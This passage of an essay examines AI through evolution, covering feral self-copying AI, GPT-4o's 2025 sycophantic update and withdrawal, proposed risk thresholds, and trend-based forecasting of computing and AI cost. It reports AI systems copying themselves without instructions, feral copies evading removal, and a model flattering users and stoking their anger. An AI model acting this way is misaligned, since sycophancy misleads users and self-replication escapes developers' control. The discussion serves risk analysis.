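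The arithmetic supports their point about testing. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in a million uses. Testers who try it 10,000 times have about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If the public then uses the model 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit instructions. They say that this isn't yet a result of evolution but could lead to an ecosystem. As with computer viruses, copying alone would not be enough to keep evolution going.

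In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the precautionary principle counts the harm a technology might do but not the harm of going without it. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more burning of fossil fuels, and the resulting air pollution killed tens of thousands of people. But he accepts that the principle may be justified for irreversible catastrophes, and he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute involved in the original paper, summarizes the paper's recommendation as complete and centralised human control over the reproduction of AI. Enforcing that would also mean restricting open models, which goes much further than the ban Boudry supports.

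Both sides also expect feral AI to be hard to eliminate. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare eliminating it to treating bacteria with antibiotics. Suppose there are 100 copies of a feral program, of which 90 are easy to find and 10 are good at hiding. A search that removes 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second will remove 82 copies and leave 9 of each kind. If the survivors multiply back to 100 and their offspring inherit their ability to hide, half of the new population will be good at hiding. The same search then removes only 50 copies. After the survivors multiply back to 100 again, it removes 18.

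Boudry accepts this but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though he mentions one exception, the mammoths and other large animals that early humans helped drive to extinction. Those animals faced a far more intelligent rival, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. That competition would help us only if the domesticated systems were at least nearly as capable as the feral ones and still followed instructions.

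### What users selected in GPT-4o

In *The Resource Frame*, from AI Prospects, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI need not acquire an animal's drive to stay alive. Evolution tests whole animals, and one that fails to survive and reproduce passes nothing on. AI developers test parameters, designs and training methods, and keep those that perform a task well. Even a failed attempt helps determine the next adjustment in training, and whether a particular system goes on running is not part of the test. Drexler instead worries about the effects of selecting for AI that pleases people, as developers and customers do. He fears that AI will become so good at giving people what they seem to want that it damages their judgement, as social media has already done by competing for attention.

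Drexler concludes that current development methods don't produce a basic drive to survive by default, and that companies can build highly capable AI that people can still steer. It remains uncertain whether competition will reward companies for doing so. Training doesn't test whether a model can survive, but after release its survival can depend on its traits.

Two episodes involving OpenAI's model GPT-4o show selection that nobody intended. On 25 April 2025 the company updated the model, then the main one in its chatbot ChatGPT. In training the new version, it had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The resulting model praised bad ideas and encouraged people in their doubts and anger. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, so the company released it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three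 days later.

Whether this was evolution again depends on what we count as an individual. If we count answers, they varied, and the kinds that users liked became more common. But one answer isn't the parent of another, and training was changing a single set of parameters, so Lewontin's condition of heredity fails. If we count versions of GPT-4o, all three of his conditions roughly held. The old and new versions differed, and the new one inherited most of its predecessor's behaviour. OpenAI ran far more copies of the new version for a few days and then of the old one, so selection among versions first favoured flattery and then went against it.

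On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI let paying subscribers choose the old model again. GPT-4o survived partly because its manner was warmer than GPT-5's, which met Godfrey-Smith's requirement of a causal link. But it survived without reproducing, because OpenAI just kept running the old file. Heredity played a part only about a week later, when OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier in response to the complaints. Even then, GPT-5 did not get the trait by descent, because engineers were copying what users missed. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

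The case of GPT-4o partly supports Hendrycks, who warned in 2023 that training on human approval could produce yes-men and that people would find it hard to switch off systems they depended on. But the campaign for GPT-4o's return came from users, not from the model, and OpenAI could still end its use because it had never published the parameters. If it had published them, anyone with powerful enough hardware could have kept the model running.

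The episodes also fit Boudry's view. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry (2026) attributes ChatGPT's obsequiousness to domestication. Users who click on the answers they like resemble the owners of pointer dogs in Darwin's example of unconscious selection. A breeder can thus fully control reproduction and still get a trait that no one asked for.

Another letter in PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), offers a way to tell when such pressures become more dangerous. It proposes that regulators check an AI system for five properties:

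- It can create copies of itself without human help.
- Changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It has some way of producing variants, such as rewriting its own code.
- Something favours some variants over others, which could be a benchmark, users' engagement or success in the market.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

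GPT-4o was under pressure from users and the market, but OpenAI made the copies and the variants. Rana and Singh would require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry and would forbid systems from acquiring computing power on their own. The records would also help settle the factual part of the dispute by showing which models had more descendants and which traits those models shared.

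### Whether the pace is a human choice

Competition can speed up AI development even while people control every copy of every model. Suppose two companies can each develop AI slowly or fast. If both go slowly, each makes a profit of 3. If both go fast, each makes only 2, because rushing is expensive and causes accidents. If only one goes fast, it makes 4 and the other makes 1. Each company earns more by going fast whatever its rival does, so both choose to go fast and each makes 2, even though both would have preferred the 3 they could have made if both had gone slowly.

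A regulator can change this by fining companies that go fast. With a fine of 2, a fast company makes 2 against a slow rival and nothing against a fast one, and going slowly now earns more in both cases. Companies can stay as competitive as before, because the fine changes what competition rewards, much as passengers' fear of crashes did for airlines.

Nuclear power is the better precedent for slowing AI down. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think safety rules became so strict that they held the industry back considerably. If those analysts are right, people slowed down a powerful technology even though companies and states were competing over it. But electricity is hard to send across the world, so a country that builds fewer reactors doesn't lose its customers to distant suppliers. Companies can sell access to an AI model almost anywhere, so one country's limits might move AI development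 elsewhere, unless that country has most of the necessary chips or engineers. If the two players in the example are states, they also have no regulator above them to impose the fine, so they would have to agree to slow down and be able to check on each other.

Feral AI would take the decision away from people more completely. Hendrycks argues that it would also evolve extremely fast, because evolution depends on the number of generations, and software could go through many of them in minutes. Steels finds the potential speed "deeply alarming" because AI systems could pass on what they had learned and design improvements without waiting for lucky mutations. The ability to design improvements is a stronger reason to expect speed than the number of generations, since Tierra's programs went through generations very quickly and still stopped producing anything new.

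Copying a model file takes little time, but training a leading model from scratch takes months on a very large number of specialised chips. A feral system would have to steal or buy that computing power without the chips' owners noticing. It might spread and make small changes to itself quickly but still fall behind the domesticated models that companies train in their data centres. If so, the first feral AI systems would probably not determine the pace of progress, though they could do a great deal of damage.

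For the near future, the pace of AI still depends on human decisions, made by many people who are competing with one another. A forecaster who extends the recent trend assumes that they will keep competing under roughly the same rules. It would be just as risky to assume that governments will slow AI development whenever the dangers become clear, since that may require rivals to agree. Climate scientists publish separate projections for different policies because future warming depends on what governments do about emissions, and AI forecasters could do the same.

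## How fast machines change, and whether the curve can be extended

Forecasters who extend the recent trend sometimes support it by comparing speeds. The brains of our ancestors took about three million years to triple in volume, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for decades. The *darwin*, a unit that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1949, lets us measure both in the same way. One darwin is change by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) per million years. If a trait goes from *x₁* to *x₂* in *t* million years, then

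rate in darwins = (ln *x₂* − ln *x₁*) / *t*.

A tripling of brain size in three million years is a rate of ln 3 / 3, or about 0.37 darwins. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, fitted a line to 233 fossil specimens covering 3.19 million years and found a similar rate, 0.42 darwins. For chips, a doubling every two years is ln 2 / 0.000002, or about 350,000 darwins, so they have changed nearly a million times as fast as brains did.

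The same arithmetic gives odd results for other products. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) includes cost records for 66 technologies, including milk production in the United States. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year over 79 years. That is 20,000 darwins, nearly 50,000 times the rate for brains, but it is not a reason to forecast dramatic change in dairy farming.

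### Why evolution looks fastest over short intervals

Living things can also change at thousands of darwins when measured over only a few years. In Trinidad, many guppies live below waterfalls among larger fish that eat the adults. Researchers moved some of them above the falls in two streams, where there had been no guppies and the only predator was a small killifish. *Evaluation of the Rate of Evolution in Natural Populations of Guppies* (Reznick, Shaw and colleagues, 1997) compared descendants of the moved guppies with guppies from below the falls, after raising both groups in the same laboratory conditions for two generations so that any remaining differences would be genetic.

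With fewer predators, guppies gained less by breeding early. After four years in one stream, males took 72.7 days to mature instead of 60.6, a rate of change of about 45,000 darwins. No animal could keep this up for long, since after a century at that rate male guppies would take about 15 years to mature. The males had levelled off by the fourth year, which is partly why the rate measured over 7.5 years was only 13,900 darwins.

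| Change | Measured over | Rate in darwins |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume of human ancestors | 3.19 million years | 0.42 |
| Age at which male guppies mature | 7.5 years | 13,900 |
| Cost of milk in the United States | 79 years | 20,000 |
| Age at which male guppies mature | 4 years | 45,000 |
| Cost of solar panels | 34 years | 100,000 |
| Cost of a transistor | 38 years | 500,000 |

Artificial selection can produce faster change than wild guppies show. Reznick and colleagues cite rates of 12,000 to 200,000 darwins for artificial selection experiments, so the fastest came within a factor of two of the growth rate of transistor counts. Typical fossil rates are around one darwin.

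Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, explained the gap with three imaginary populations that change by the same amount in every generation. The first always changes in the same direction and moves 100 steps in 100 generations. The second alternates between up and down and is never more than one step from where it began. The third moves up or down at random and typically ends about ten steps from its start. All three have the same rate when measured over one generation, but over 100 generations the random population appears to change about ten times more slowly than the first, and the alternating one at least 100 times more slowly. Rates measured from real fossils fall as the measurement interval lengthens, almost exactly as the alternating population's do.

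Brain size shows the same effect. Gingerich inferred that average brain size typically rose or fell by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, compared with a long-run trend of 0.00011 per generation. The short-term rate is roughly 600 darwins. Compared with that rate, chips changed a few hundred times as fast as brains, rather than a million times.

Part of this is arithmetic. If the amount of change doesn't depend on the length of the interval, dividing by that length makes change over long intervals look slow. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, examined six well-known collections of evolutionary rates and found that differences in interval length explained over 99% of the pattern. They recommend plotting total change against time instead. *Three modes of evolution?* (2024) takes that approach to fossil series and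 concludes that changes are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand. *Fluctuating selection* attributes this to selection that keeps a trait near a very slowly moving optimum.

Total change is also a fairer way to compare machines with animals. Brain volume in our ancestors went through slightly less than two doublings. The entire range of mammal body weight, from the smallest shrew to the blue whale, is about 25 doublings. Kurzweil counted 32 doublings in computer performance between the Second World War and 2001. The history of computing is therefore unusual less for its speed than for continuing in one direction, like the first of Gingerich's imaginary populations. The guppies stopped changing when they reached an age at maturity that suited their new home, whereas buyers of computers have always found a use for more power. Forecasters have to judge whether that demand,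 and engineers' ability to meet it, will last, which they can't learn from a rate in darwins.

### Arrowheads, songs and cars

Machines may change quickly because people can pass on what they learn instead of waiting for mutations. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) tested whether culture evolves faster than biology by comparing 573 rates of change in artefacts such as pots, clay pipes and houses with 503 rates in animals' bodies. Perreault compared the rates over equal intervals. Over one year, the typical rate was about 22,000 darwins for artefacts and 14,700 for animals. Over a thousand years, it was about 350 for artefacts and 61 for animals, so a typical artefact's dimensions changed by 42% and a typical animal's by 6%.

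Culture therefore does seem to change faster, and the difference grows with time. But Perreault's fastest single rate, for the length of iron and steel projectile points in Saskatchewan, was about 615,000 darwins, well above the rate for transistors. An arrowhead maker can easily make the next batch longer, but it would be much harder to keep doing so for fifty years in a row.

Lambert, Leroi and colleagues (2020), by contrast, found that modern culture changes at about the same rate as Darwin's finches, two kinds of moth and a snail, according to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*. Biologists had studied all these animals because they hoped to see evolution happening. The team analysed 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 medical articles, and tracked traits such as loud guitars, wheelbase and engine power. Leroi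 thinks people's love of the familiar holds back cultural change. Guitar rock, for example, goes out of fashion and then returns.

The two studies used different methods and different animals, which may be why they disagree. Perreault left open whether the results extend to information technology, and Lambert and colleagues accepted that some technologies may change faster than organisms. The cars are the most useful case because engineers design both cars and chips by starting from earlier models, so evolution can't explain why chips changed so much faster. A better explanation is that shrinking a transistor makes it cheaper and faster and reduces its power use all at once, while a car has to stay big enough for people to fit inside.

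### One curve for life and computing

Some forecasters nevertheless treat life and computing as parts of one process that keeps speeding up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, while the computers that control robots doubled in power every year or two. At those rates, robots should pass through the levels of animal intelligence about ten million times as fast as animals did.

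Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match a human brain by scaling up from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because programmers already knew how to detect edges and movement as it does. Matching the retina took about a billion instructions a second. A human brain is about 75,000 times as heavy, so it should need nearly 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In the book *Robot* (1999), Moravec expected robots with roughly the abilities of a lizard in 2010, a mouse in 2020, a monkey in 2030 and a human in 2040.

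The hardware arrived early. A graphics card that Nvidia began selling in 2022 for about $1,600 can do around 8 × 10¹³ simple operations a second. But the abilities did not come in the order of the ladder. By 2023 language models were writing essays and computer programs, and no robot could get around and look after itself as well as a mouse. The order of the rungs reflects how animals evolved, and developers who train a model on human writing don't have to follow it. (Moravec had pointed out in the 1980s that computers find a one-year-old's perception and movement harder than an adult's reasoning, which should have made a ladder of this kind doubtful.)

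Kurzweil argued that progress accelerates because each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods for building the next, and because success attracts more resources. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the new body plans of the Cambrian tens of millions, and our own species hundreds of thousands. Technology continued the trend. The wheel and the control of fire took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took less than ten years. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

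That total comes from counting each whole decade at the rate reached by its end. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 15,000 years. The larger problem is that nobody has defined a year of progress, so we could not check either figure in 2100.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) that economic growth has sped up in jumps rather than along a smooth curve. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth became nearly 280 times faster in the first jump and 60 times faster in the second. If machines that could do most human work caused a third jump of similar size, the economy's doubling time would fall to between three weeks and three months.

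Hanson's argument doesn't require machines to evolve, and it allows for long periods in which the growth rate stays the same. But it relies on only two jumps and rough guesses about the size of prehistoric populations. It also gives little basis for predicting when the next jump will come. Someone studying farming societies in 1500 who knew of one earlier jump would have had no good way to predict the steam engine from the growth figures.

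### Objections to the curve, and the replies

Lists of milestones can show acceleration even if there has been none. Suppose someone lists events from a billion years ago, a hundred million, ten million and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is a tenth as long as the one before, so progress seems to speed up towards the present. Someone in ancient Rome could have made a similar list in which progress seemed to speed up towards their own time. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so most lists will show this pattern to some degree.

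The forecaster Theodore Modis, who had collected such lists, criticised Kurzweil's use of them in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), objecting that the choice of milestones is subjective and that exponential growth in nature eventually slows into an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil had defended the trend in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by arguing that it appeared in all fifteen lists he took from different sources, such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. This answers the charge that one person picked the events to suit a theory, but all fifteen sources could still share a bias towards the recent past.

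Perreault's results add to the doubt. Archaeologists can usually date recent objects more precisely, so they measure recent change over shorter intervals. This makes it look faster, for the same reason that evolution looks faster in guppies than in fossils. Perreault thinks this could account for much of the apparent acceleration in human technology.

Kurzweil's evidence from computers is better, because their speed can be measured. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines were famous ones, which may have made the trend look smoother than it was, but the growth would have been enormous whichever machines he had picked.

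The acceleration may not have continued. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), found that the performance of graphics chips per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, a 64-fold gain over the fifteen years. If the doubling time had merely stayed at one year, the gain would have been about 33,000-fold. Chips gained more than 64-fold in the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use, but makers can reduce precision only so far.

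Another objection is that the industry itself made the trend smooth. Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, described Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, as "a set of industry expectations and goals". From the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps of what each new generation would need and when. A company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to spend whatever it took to keep up.

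Kurzweil replied that computers had improved exponentially long before there was a chip industry to set targets. He argued that transistors on a chip were the fifth technology to drive the trend, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and that a sixth would follow when chips reached their limits. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the trend began with Moore, but the targets can still explain why it was so regular after that. A trend that depends on a target can end if companies decide that meeting the target is no longer worth the money. The move to a new technology also depends on demand. When processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s, designers turned to chips that do many calculations at once because customers were still willing to pay for more power.

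The computer scientist Jaron Lanier accepted that hardware was improving but denied that software was. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he wrote that programs grew slower and more bloated as processors became faster, so a machine with the power of a brain might have nothing worthwhile to run. Kurzweil cited speech recognition in reply. In 1985 a program cost $5,000 and had a vocabulary of a thousand words. In 2000 one cost $50, had a vocabulary of a hundred thousand words, and could recognize continuous speech.

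At the time Lanier had the better general point, since office software did not become a thousand times more useful when computers became a thousand times faster. Neural networks changed that, because developers don't write most of a model's abilities by hand and can often improve a model just by training a larger version on more data. Faster hardware therefore improves software much more directly than it did in 2000. Kurzweil was right about the result, but it depended on how people train neural networks and was not inevitable.

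### Forecasts that use only a technology's own record

A forecaster can extend a trend without any theory of evolution. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making aeroplanes fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. *Wright's law* applies this to other products:

cost = *aX*⁻ʷ,

where *X* is the number made so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *w* measures how quickly costs fall. The general version of Moore's law uses time instead of production, so that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year.

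Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart when output grows exponentially. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total output. If total output doubles every two years, cost will fall by about 11% a year, and a graph of cost against time will fit Moore's law perfectly. If output then grows only half as fast, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by about 5% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 11%. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two on past data and found that Wright's law did only slightly better. Their forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

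Farmer and Lafond measured how reliable such forecasts are. They dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the records showed no clear improvement. For each of the other 53, they started from past dates, averaged the yearly change in cost over the previous six years, and extended that average up to 20 years ahead. They made more than 6,000 forecasts this way and compared each with the actual cost.

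They modelled the logarithm of the cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it changes by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up instead of cancelling out. If the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* yearly changes, the average squared error for a forecast *T* years ahead grows roughly in proportion to

*T* + *T*²/*m*.

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from errors in estimating the drift. With *m* = 5, the expression is 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year forecast, so the typical error at twenty years is about nine times the error at one year (the square root of 100/1.2). A longer record reduces the second term but not the first. The real errors were somewhat larger than the model implies, because good years tended to follow good years and bad years tended to follow bad ones, but they grew with the length of the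 forecast as expected.

Technologies that improved quickly were also less predictable. Farmer and Lafond's estimates for transistors imply that their cost would most likely fall by a factor of about 150 in ten years, but the 95% range runs from about 15 to 1,500. A ten-year forecast based on this trend is therefore likely to be off by a factor of several in either direction.

The choice of technologies matters too. The 13 that Farmer and Lafond dropped included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year over its 20-year record. Reactors, like chips, are copied and modified from one generation to the next. Experts kept expecting them to become cheaper, and for several decades their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

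If evolving technologies generally speed up, as the law of accelerating returns claims, forecasts that assume a constant rate of improvement should be too cautious, especially over long periods. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that progress was slightly slower than forecast. They had less data for the longer forecasts, and they note that other studies have found accelerating improvement in computers over longer periods. But if computers accelerate and most other evolving technologies don't, the cause must be something specific to computing.

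### How dated predictions have fared

Recent AI forecasts have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting political events) underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took between six and 18.

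Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow, although Todd meant them to show what would happen if the trend continued. Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Extending a trend in benchmark scores is riskier than extending a trend in costs, because scores tend to rise slowly when nearly all the problems are too hard, quickly when many are just within reach, and slowly again near 100%. The forecaster has to guess where on this S-shaped curve the models are.

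Todd's findings give little support to Kurzweil's 2001 claim that people underestimate progress because they imagine it continuing at its present speed. Kurzweil was writing about the long term, and thought people usually *over*estimate what will happen in the short term. The forecasts Todd scored covered only eighteen months. They were also not independent tests, because they all covered the same period in one industry. If AI companies had run short of money or chips in 2025, nearly all the same forecasts might have been too high.

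Some people who extend trend lines had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters still beat the ten best AI systems, but by only 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to rule out luck. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The prediction was therefore roughly right, and making it required no knowledge of evolution.

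Moravec and Kurzweil both discussed evolution in their forecasts, but they based their hardware dates on a trend line and an estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec estimated about 10¹⁴ operations a second and expected an affordable machine to reach that in the 2020s, which was about right. Kurzweil used 2 × 10¹⁶ and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it around 2023, but computers at that price fell short by a factor of at least ten. Neither result is evidence about whether computing is a continuation of life, because the dates did not depend on evolution.

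A prediction can support the evolutionary reasoning only if it differs from what the trend line alone would predict. Kurzweil's claim that evolutionary processes accelerate is such a prediction, but nuclear power and Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts count against it. The claim that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits is harder to test, because a supporter can always say the replacement is coming.

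Spending on AI may provide a test of these two views. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million to $100 billion in about eight years, and companies cannot keep multiplying their budgets like this for long. If progress depends mainly on what companies spend and build, as Wright's law suggests, it should slow when budgets grow more slowly. If Kurzweil is right, people or AI systems will find another way to keep up the pace.

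## Evolution as an estimate of what it costs to create intelligence

Some forecasters use evolution to estimate a cost instead of a speed. Evolution produced human brains with a finite number of animals in a finite time. If engineers can do the job at least as efficiently, the work that evolution did is the most that human-level AI should cost. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Undirected evolution produced human intelligence.
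2. Engineers can do what undirected evolution did, and with less waste.
3. So human-level AI is feasible, at no more than evolution's cost.

Moravec made an early version of this argument in 1976, long before his ladder of lizards, mice and monkeys. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it, and concluded that engineers should succeed in building intelligent machines "in short order". The comparison is much better evidence that such machines are possible than of when they will arrive, since people had watched birds for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

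The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of this argument in a paper on what might follow from machines more intelligent than humans (Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*). Chalmers argued that if evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, then we can probably produce human-level AI before long. Few scientists would dispute that evolution worked without miracles, but the inference that we can do the same before long is doubtful.

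Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two ways of defending that step. One is to argue that if evolution solved the problem without any understanding, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably find their own solution. The other is to argue that engineers could run evolution again on a computer, using genetic algorithms. The first defence needs separate evidence that engineers are good at this kind of problem, and the second needs an estimate of the computation involved. Both assume that evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky.

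There is some evidence that engineers do *worse* than nature. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) cites AI researcher Paul Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. But these figures cover what it takes to build and run a technology, while the second premise is about what it takes to design one. For example, an aeroplane uses far more energy than a goose, but people designed it in decades.

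### Whether Earth was lucky

Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that one planet would still find that evolution had produced them, because the other planets would have nobody to notice the failures. Shulman and Bostrom point out that because of this *observation selection effect*, our existence can't directly show that intelligence is easy to evolve. If Earth was that lucky, engineers who repeated its history once would almost certainly get nothing intelligent, and the resources evolution used on Earth would vastly underestimate what the engineers would need.

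Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from the fact that we exist. In one thought experiment, a god tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and you are one of them. According to the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists, so heads and tails are still equally likely. According to the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is evidence for the larger group, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

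The self-indication assumption strongly favours the argument for AI. If intelligence is easy to evolve, there should be vastly more observers like us, so under this assumption our existence would make that hypothesis up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom note that this would outweigh almost any biological evidence to the contrary. The assumption would also make us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided we had given that idea any chance beforehand. That it leads to such strong conclusions from so little evidence is a reason to distrust it.

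On the self-sampling assumption, we have to look at the history of life in more detail. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, not that clever animals evolved anywhere else. Yet the last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also became unusually intelligent. So getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal probably didn't take much luck.

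This evidence has gaps. Octopus and crow brains may work in ways that could never lead to human abilities, just as a chess program can't be extended into a general intelligence. The worm-like ancestor may already have had some rare feature that all its intelligent descendants needed to become intelligent. And no other living species has reached the human level, although Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so.

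The timing of our evolution is also evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter observed that intelligence took over four billion years to appear on Earth, a large part of the time that the planet can support life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to have appeared earlier. If it usually took far longer than planets stay habitable, the few planets where it did evolve would still have to produce it within their habitable period. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably rare.

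But the timing also limits how many lucky steps there could have been. Hanson, the economist who proposed that growth speeds up in jumps, compared evolution to a person with one hour to open five locks by trial and error. If we hear only about the people who succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will both have opened in roughly a quarter of an hour, because anyone who took much longer would have failed. The time left at the end is typically about as long as the time between opening one hard lock and the next, so someone who finishes with a lot of time left probably didn't face many hard locks.

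If intelligence requires *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them by time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Suppose that Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and that we appeared after 4.4 billion. Of all the planets like Earth on which intelligence ever evolves, the share on which it evolves at least this early is

(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ.

That probability is 21% for seven steps but only about 1% for twenty, so our ancestors can't have got through hundreds of hard steps by luck. A single step could still have been almost impossible, because the calculation limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was.

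Which step that was matters for AI. If it was the origin of life, engineers can ignore it, because they already have working computers. If it was something about how neurons process information, they may have to solve the same problem. The octopuses and crows suggest that most of the difficulty, if there was any, came before the first nervous systems or after crow-level intelligence. I would not infer more than that from them, and Shulman and Bostrom claim only that the selection effect weakens the argument without destroying it.

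### What it would take to repeat evolution

To estimate the computation, Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. They then asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of this in one year. Their answer was between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how much detail the simulation of a neuron needs. (The lower figure looks too low by a factor of about a thousand, since even their cheapest kind of neuron comes to around 10³⁴.)

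A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the range is a total of 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Shulman and Bostrom noted that ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, which adds up to 15 *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, in a century. A supercomputer improved that much would only just reach the bottom of the range by running for a year. They concluded that copying evolution directly was far out of reach, so this version of the argument works only if engineers can create intelligence with much less computation than evolution used.

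Shulman and Bostrom gave several reasons to expect engineers to need less computation than evolution did to create intelligence. Evolution didn't select specifically for intelligence, and much of the selection was for other things, such as immune defences against parasites that kept evolving too. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. In dangerous surroundings, most animals died too young for the benefits of learning to outweigh its drawbacks. Engineers could avoid these inefficiencies, and could set a series of gradually harder tests, as Lenski and colleagues did in Avida. They thought the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and saw no way to narrow that down.

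Engineers would have to simulate an environment to test their artificial animals in, which evolution did not, and this raises the estimate. A simple world of games or mathematical problems would take little computation. If an accurate copy of the natural environment were needed, simulating it could take far more computation than simulating the brains, though Shulman and Bostrom see little reason to think that nature is the best place to evolve abstract reasoning.

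### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known estimate in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It forecast when companies could afford to train *transformative AI*, which would speed up world economic growth about tenfold. Cotra compared the computation needed for this with several biological quantities, or *anchors*. The largest was the evolution anchor, the computation that all animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons:

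1. The first nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. On average, about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time. This is a middle estimate of the number of nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms.
3. Each performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second. The nematode *C. elegans* has around 7,500 connections between its neurons.
4. The total is 10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

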